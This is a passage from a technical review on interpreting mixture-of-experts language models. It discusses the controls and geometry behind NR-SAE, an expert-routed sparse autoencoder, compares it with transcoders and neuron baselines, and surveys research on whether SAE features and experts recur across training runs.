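The training runs were also short. Mudide and colleagues trained on about 80 times as many tokens, and a wide dictionary might need longer to converge. NR-SAE's lead in reconstruction over the wide rank control grew from 0.028 after two million tokens to 0.038 after ten million, so the control showed no sign of catching up. But the learning rate was falling towards the end of the run, so these figures don't show what longer training would do.

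The NR-SAE runs came from an earlier experiment, in which Bistras and Johnson consulted the evaluation text while choosing the activation rule. They then trained the controls with the same settings. They acknowledge that this could favour NR-SAE.

### Naming the expert names a subspace

Part of the advantage may be geometric. A routed expert in Gemma 4 has 704 neurons, and its output is $y = Wh$, where $h$ holds their activations and $W$ is a matrix with 2,816 rows and 704 columns. The output is always a linear combination of those columns, so it lies in a subspace with at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions. All the entries of a dictionary reserved for that expert can lie in this subspace.

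If an expert's outputs were spread evenly over its subspace, a random direction inside that subspace would capture 1/704 of an output's squared length on average, while a random direction in the full space would capture 1/2,816. Dictionary entries in the right subspace would therefore capture four times as much squared length, even if they were otherwise random. This would also be true in a model whose router assigned tokens to experts at random, so NR-SAE could beat its controls even if the router had not grouped tokens in any meaningful way.

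The argument holds only if different experts write into different subspaces. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares the 128-dimensional output subspaces of experts in the same layer. Those of ZAYA1-8B overlap 1.58 times as much as random subspaces would, and those of OLMoE and Qwen overlap less. Experts in these models therefore write in fairly distinct directions. If Gemma 4 is similar, knowing which expert produced an output narrows the range of directions its dictionary has to represent.

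Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much of the lead this explains. One could do so with a version of Boix-Adsera's Gaussian control, replacing each expert's outputs with random vectors with the same mean and covariance. These vectors would lie in the same subspaces but contain no sparse features. If NR-SAE led by as much on them as on real outputs, geometry would be enough to explain the lead.

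Another missing control is a learned router over the same 128 dictionaries, as in a Switch SAE. It would show whether the model's own routing is better than the routing an SAE can learn, or only removes the need to train a router.

### The expert's own neurons

Herbst and colleagues argue for reading experts without a trained dictionary, and an expert's own neurons are an obvious alternative to NR-SAE. Since $y = Wh$ is already a sum of one term per neuron, a baseline could keep the four largest terms from each expert without any training. Bistras and Johnson describe this baseline but haven't run it. The comparison would be inexact because the baseline chooses from 704 candidates instead of 512 and its coefficients can be negative. In the prediction task, it would also have to run the expert it is meant to predict.

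This baseline matters because the layer's routed experts have 90,112 neurons in total, more than NR-SAE has entries. Each expert's dictionary also has only 512 entries, fewer than the 704 dimensions the expert can write into, whereas SAEs normally have many more entries than dimensions. If an expert stores more features than it has dimensions to write into, its dictionary can't include them all.

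Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that, in dense models, whether neurons or transcoders do better depends on the measure. They kept only a layer's most active neurons and trained a linear map to correct the result. This method left more variance unexplained than transcoders did, but it changed the model's predictions less. Explained variance is the only quality measure Bistras and Johnson report, so NR-SAE could explain more variance than the neurons and still lose more of the information the model uses.

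Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a transcoder on one expert layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and only 25.6% of the layer's neurons had a closely matching dictionary entry. They worry that a transcoder with about as many entries as the layer has neurons mostly learns an imperfect copy of those neurons. They recommend at least four times as many entries as neurons, which in practice rules out using transcoders on expert layers. NR-SAE has 0.73 times as many entries as neurons. Its transcoder version, unlike theirs, has a separate dictionary for each expert, but the concern applies to it too.

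### A dictionary trained without knowing the expert

None of the controls is an ordinary SAE on the layer's summed output. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained such SAEs on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million entries each, then worked out which experts activate each entry. This is possible because the encoder's score is linear in the layer's output. If $w_m$ is the encoder row of an active entry $m$, its activation is

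$$z_m = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,(w_m \cdot y_i) + b_m$$

and each term in the sum is the contribution of one expert.

In layer 30, the top expert for an active entry supplied on average 51% of the positive contributions to it, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. Zhuo and colleagues call an expert dominant for an entry if its average share is at least 20%. By this definition, 62% of entries had one dominant expert, 23% had two and 14% had none. The SAE had no information about experts, so these results are independent evidence that many dictionary entries naturally belong to one expert.

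However, the 20% threshold is less demanding than it looks. The paper compares it with an even split among all 128 experts, which would give each expert 0.8%. But an entry for one particular word may occur with nearly the same eight experts every time, and an even split among those would give each expert 12.5%. Also, by the subspace argument, an entry whose direction lies in one expert's subspace will get most of its activation from that expert.

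The remaining 38% of entries are a problem for NR-SAE, which has to assign every entry to a single expert. If two experts both write a feature, each of their dictionaries needs a copy, as in a Switch SAE. Bistras and Johnson have not counted duplicates.

### Meaning, prediction and the rest of the layer

Bistras and Johnson haven't labelled any entries or scored their interpretability, so better reconstruction might not mean clearer features. They suggest using the dictionaries to test Lasy and colleagues' claim that each expert handles many unrelated features. Zhuo and colleagues had a language model describe up to 2,000 of the entries that each expert dominates, and found a few themes for most experts. One expert in layer 30 mainly writes features for Java and Android, another for front-end web code, and a third for geography and weather. These findings may not contradict Lasy and colleagues,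 who studied the features that lead the router to choose an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues studied the features the expert writes.

The effect on the model's predictions is also unknown, because Bistras and Johnson haven't measured loss recovered. NR-SAE's score is computed on the eight expert outputs separately, but later layers receive only their weighted sum. Suppose two experts' weighted outputs are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), which sum to (0, 2). Dictionaries that reproduce the first coordinate and miss the second capture 18/20, or 90%, of the separate outputs' squared length. Yet their reconstructions sum to (0, 0), which misses the layer's whole contribution. Large errors in the separate reconstructions can also cancel in the sum.

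Even a perfect NR-SAE would leave out the shared expert. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced 23 short prompts through the neurons of the same Gemma 4 model and found that in most layers, the routed experts together had less than half of the influence on the prediction. They caution that a flaw in the tracing method could explain this result. If the result is correct, a dictionary for the routed experts alone would miss much of what these layers do.

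### Training time

NR-SAE scores a sixteenth as many entries per token as the wide rank control, which reduces the encoder's work from about 185 million multiplications to 11.5 million. Training it still took 1.10 to 1.12 times as much processor time as training the control in the reconstruction runs, and 1.10 to 1.16 times as much in the prediction runs.

Bistras and Johnson did not finish profiling their code, so the cause is uncertain. They suspect the step that sorts tokens by expert, the many small and inefficient matrix multiplications, and the optimizer. Both layouts have about 369 million encoder and decoder weights, and the optimizer processes all of them at every step, no matter how few entries each token uses.

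## Whether a second training run finds the same features or experts

Bistras and Johnson trained NR-SAE three times and compared how well the runs reconstructed the experts' outputs. They did not check whether the runs had learned the same dictionary entries, and two runs can get similar scores with quite different dictionaries. This matters because calling a unit real can mean that it is part of the model under study, or that another training run would produce it.

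An expert is part of its model by construction, because the model computes with it. An SAE entry is fitted to the model's activations, so we need evidence that it is part of the model and that the model computes with it. Finding the same entry in repeated training runs gives some evidence for both, since a direction that every SAE finds in the same activations probably reflects those activations and not the random starting weights.

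Refitting an SAE leaves the language model unchanged, so disagreement between runs is a kind of measurement error. But retraining an expert layer usually means retraining the whole language model, which produces a different model. An expert that doesn't recur is still a working part of the original model, but an explanation of it may not apply to the retrained model.

### How many SAE features recur

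Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Dictionary entries have no fixed order, so they paired entries one to one across the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

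By this test, 42% of the 32,768 entries recurred. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries, 30% did. The share that recurred grew only slowly with more runs. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in each one appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training raised the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active entries per token lowered it.

Some of the entries that didn't recur were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description got a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who doesn't find a concept in one dictionary therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

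### What the unstable features have in common

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 entries, with 64 active at a time. For every entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had an entry with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of entries recurred in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% recurred in at most 5% of them. The average entry recurred in about 75% of the runs. Recurrence was much higher than Paulo and Belrose found, partly because the dictionary was smaller and the test ignored the encoder.

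The unstable entries matter less to the model on average. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the prediction loss, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Descriptions of unstable entries also mention surface features of text more often, with the word "substring" in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable entries. But these results are averages over ordinary text, and an unstable entry for a rare concept could still matter to someone monitoring for that concept.

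Although unstable entries rarely recur individually, together they span nearly the same subspace in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same points in a plane, and each run finds one of them. An entry can therefore describe real structure even though its exact direction is arbitrary. This can produce instability, but it may not explain every unstable entry in a real model.

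Recurrence also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which detection scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues fitted SAEs to a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply.

### What raises the overlap

More training helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference. A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and about the same L0 as the TopK SAE had 0.3% unstable entries, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Another option is to train several SAEs and build a new dictionary from the entries that recur most across them. After brief further training, such dictionaries reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE.

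Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. Across three seeds on Pythia-70M, the share of live entries that passed Paulo and Belrose's test rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also left only 1,699 of the 16,384 entries live at the sparsest setting. The number of shared entries rose from at most about 330 to about 600, but most of the rise in the percentage comes from having fewer entries to match. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an unpenalised SAE with about 1,500 entries would learn similar features, though they haven't trained one.

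Good reconstruction is poor evidence that another training run will find the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens. But in a variant of the TopK SAE, only 2% of entries matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

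Those figures may even overstate how well features would match across seeds. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. NR-SAE was trained on only ten million tokens, so its entries could differ a lot between runs even where its scores agree.

### How a feature splits

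Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. The clearest example comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, who trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They looked for entries that respond to the first letters of a word. The table gives each entry's recall, the share of inputs with a given beginning on which it is active:

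| Dictionary size | Entry | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 131,072 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 512 entries, one entry covers nearly every word that starts with "a". With 2,048, there are separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general entry misses most of those words. The "ab" entry's direction is roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction from the largest dictionary plus 0.36 times its "a" direction, so it represents both features and leaves the SAE an entry to use for something else. The largest dictionary has both the general entry and the specific ones, but someone who studied only the 2,048-entry dictionary might think that the model has no general feature for words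 starting with "a".

The size of the dictionary is one cause, and the number of entries an SAE can use at a time is another. The SAE with 2,048 entries could use 32 at a time, while the largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues let the small SAEs use as many entries at a time as the largest, the dip in the general entry disappeared.

### Whether there is one correct dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features can't be broken down further. They moved entries from larger SAEs for GPT-2 small into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the entry carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close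 counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Others were more specific versions of entries in the smaller dictionary and could replace them.

Larger dictionaries also recombined features. Six entries can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one active entry, so training for sparsity favours it even though it contains no new concept. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. The second SAE split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with "E". The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many entries also contain something that the smaller set can't express.

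Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and that researchers should choose one to suit the task. Peng and colleagues, however, argue that fixed basic features exist, and that large enough SAEs find them if enough entries can be active. In their experiments, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries.

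These measurements are compatible, because most of a small dictionary can reappear in a larger one whose additional entries are mostly combinations. The experiments also treated sparsity differently. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 entries while L0 stayed between 35 and 44, which by Peng and colleagues' account would encourage combinations. But both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found that allowing more active entries made TopK features less repeatable across seeds. Nobody has yet shown on a language model's residual stream that one sparsity setting avoids both problems.

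### Whether accurate models must share their experts

There is more theory than measurement on whether a second training run finds the same experts. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, two sparse expert layers that compute exactly the same function have the same experts, possibly in a different order. The matched experts need to agree only on inputs for which they run.

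One of the theorem's conditions is that the differences between the experts' router directions are linearly independent, so a layer can have at most one more expert than its input has dimensions. An ordinary layer with 128 experts can meet this condition, but a layer with a million one-neuron experts can't. The theorem also treats each expert as a black box, so it doesn't cover the neurons inside, which are the closest match to dictionary entries.

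Two training runs never produce exactly the same function, so one also needs to know what happens when two models are merely both accurate. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, studied data that really does come from $N$ experts plus random noise. If a model fitted to $n$ observations must recover the true experts, two such models must also resemble each other. The error in the model's overall predictions shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, however similar the experts are. The bound on the error in the individual experts has an additional factor:

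$$\Delta^{-(2N-2)}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}} \ \text{ if all experts run}, \qquad \Delta^{-(2k-2)}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}} \ \text{ if } k \ge 2 \text{ run}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average difference between the outputs of the two most similar experts. When $\Delta$ is small, one expert can change and the other can compensate, with little effect on the predictions. With eight experts, halving $\Delta$ multiplies the bound by $2^{14}$, or 16,384, if all eight run, but by four if only two run. About 16 times as much data would make up for the factor of four. Sparse routing helps because fewer experts are active together, so fewer can compensate for one another.

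With one active expert, the penalty disappears, but the guarantee covers only the output of whichever expert runs. It doesn't ensure that the same expert handles the same set of inputs throughout. The result for $k \ge 2$ has a similar gap, because the matching can change from one region of the input space to another. This gap matters for interpretation because a label for an expert is supposed to hold wherever the expert runs.

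These are upper bounds, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the true errors are as large. They also assume that the number of experts and the noise level are known and that training finds the best fit. In their model, each observation comes from one of the active experts, whereas a language model's expert layer adds the experts' outputs, which makes each expert's contribution even harder to identify.

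The largest gap between the theory and language models is that text doesn't come from a fixed set of experts that training could recover. Very different ways of dividing work among experts can also perform well, as Liu and colleagues' models with randomly assigned experts show. The theory gives conditions under which experts should recur, but no strong reason to expect those conditions in a language model.

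### Seed comparisons of trained experts

The most direct test is in a vision model. *PRISM* (2026) trains an expert model to imitate several existing vision models, its teachers, and compares which experts each teacher's task uses across seeds. Once the experts were matched, every run showed the same broad pattern. Different teachers used different groups of experts in the early and middle layers, and shared them more in the deepest layer. This evidence is encouraging but coarse, because the runs were compared by eye, with no percentage to compare with the SAE results, and because two experts can serve the same teacher while computing different things.

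Other work repeats training without testing whether the same features or experts recur. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) uses three seeds to compare how closely related, on average, the tokens sent to each expert are. These averages could agree even if each run divided the tokens differently. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) uses only one training run for each of its large models because of the cost.

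Nobody seems to have matched experts between two runs of an interpretable design such as MoE-X or Monet. Mankash and colleagues trained two Mixture of Wide Experts checkpoints but judged only one. Those two models would make a good first test. Their residual streams may represent the same information in different directions, so comparing weights by cosine similarity, as is done with SAEs, could be misleading. One could instead run both models on the same text and pair the experts that are active on the same tokens, then repeat the pairing with shuffled tokens to measure how much agreement arises by chance.

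### Fixed and adjustable resolution

An SAE lets a researcher adjust the level of detail without changing the language model. A small dictionary may have one entry for words starting with "a", and a larger one may add entries for "ab" and "ap". This is useful when the right level isn't known in advance, but each new dictionary needs its own descriptions and a test of whether its entries recur in a second training run.

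Training fixes an expert layer's resolution, so everyone who studies OLMoE, for example, works with the same experts. A researcher can group experts or look at single neurons, but can't double the number of experts without training another model, which may divide the work differently. Developers usually choose the number and size of experts for prediction quality and speed, so the experts may be too coarse for a particular concept.

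Even when the parts are fixed, a researcher has some choice about what to count as a unit. In Monet, for example, it could be a half or a pair. To get more detail than the neurons provide, a researcher has to fit a dictionary to the experts, as NR-SAE does, and then run the same tests on its entries as on those of any other SAE.
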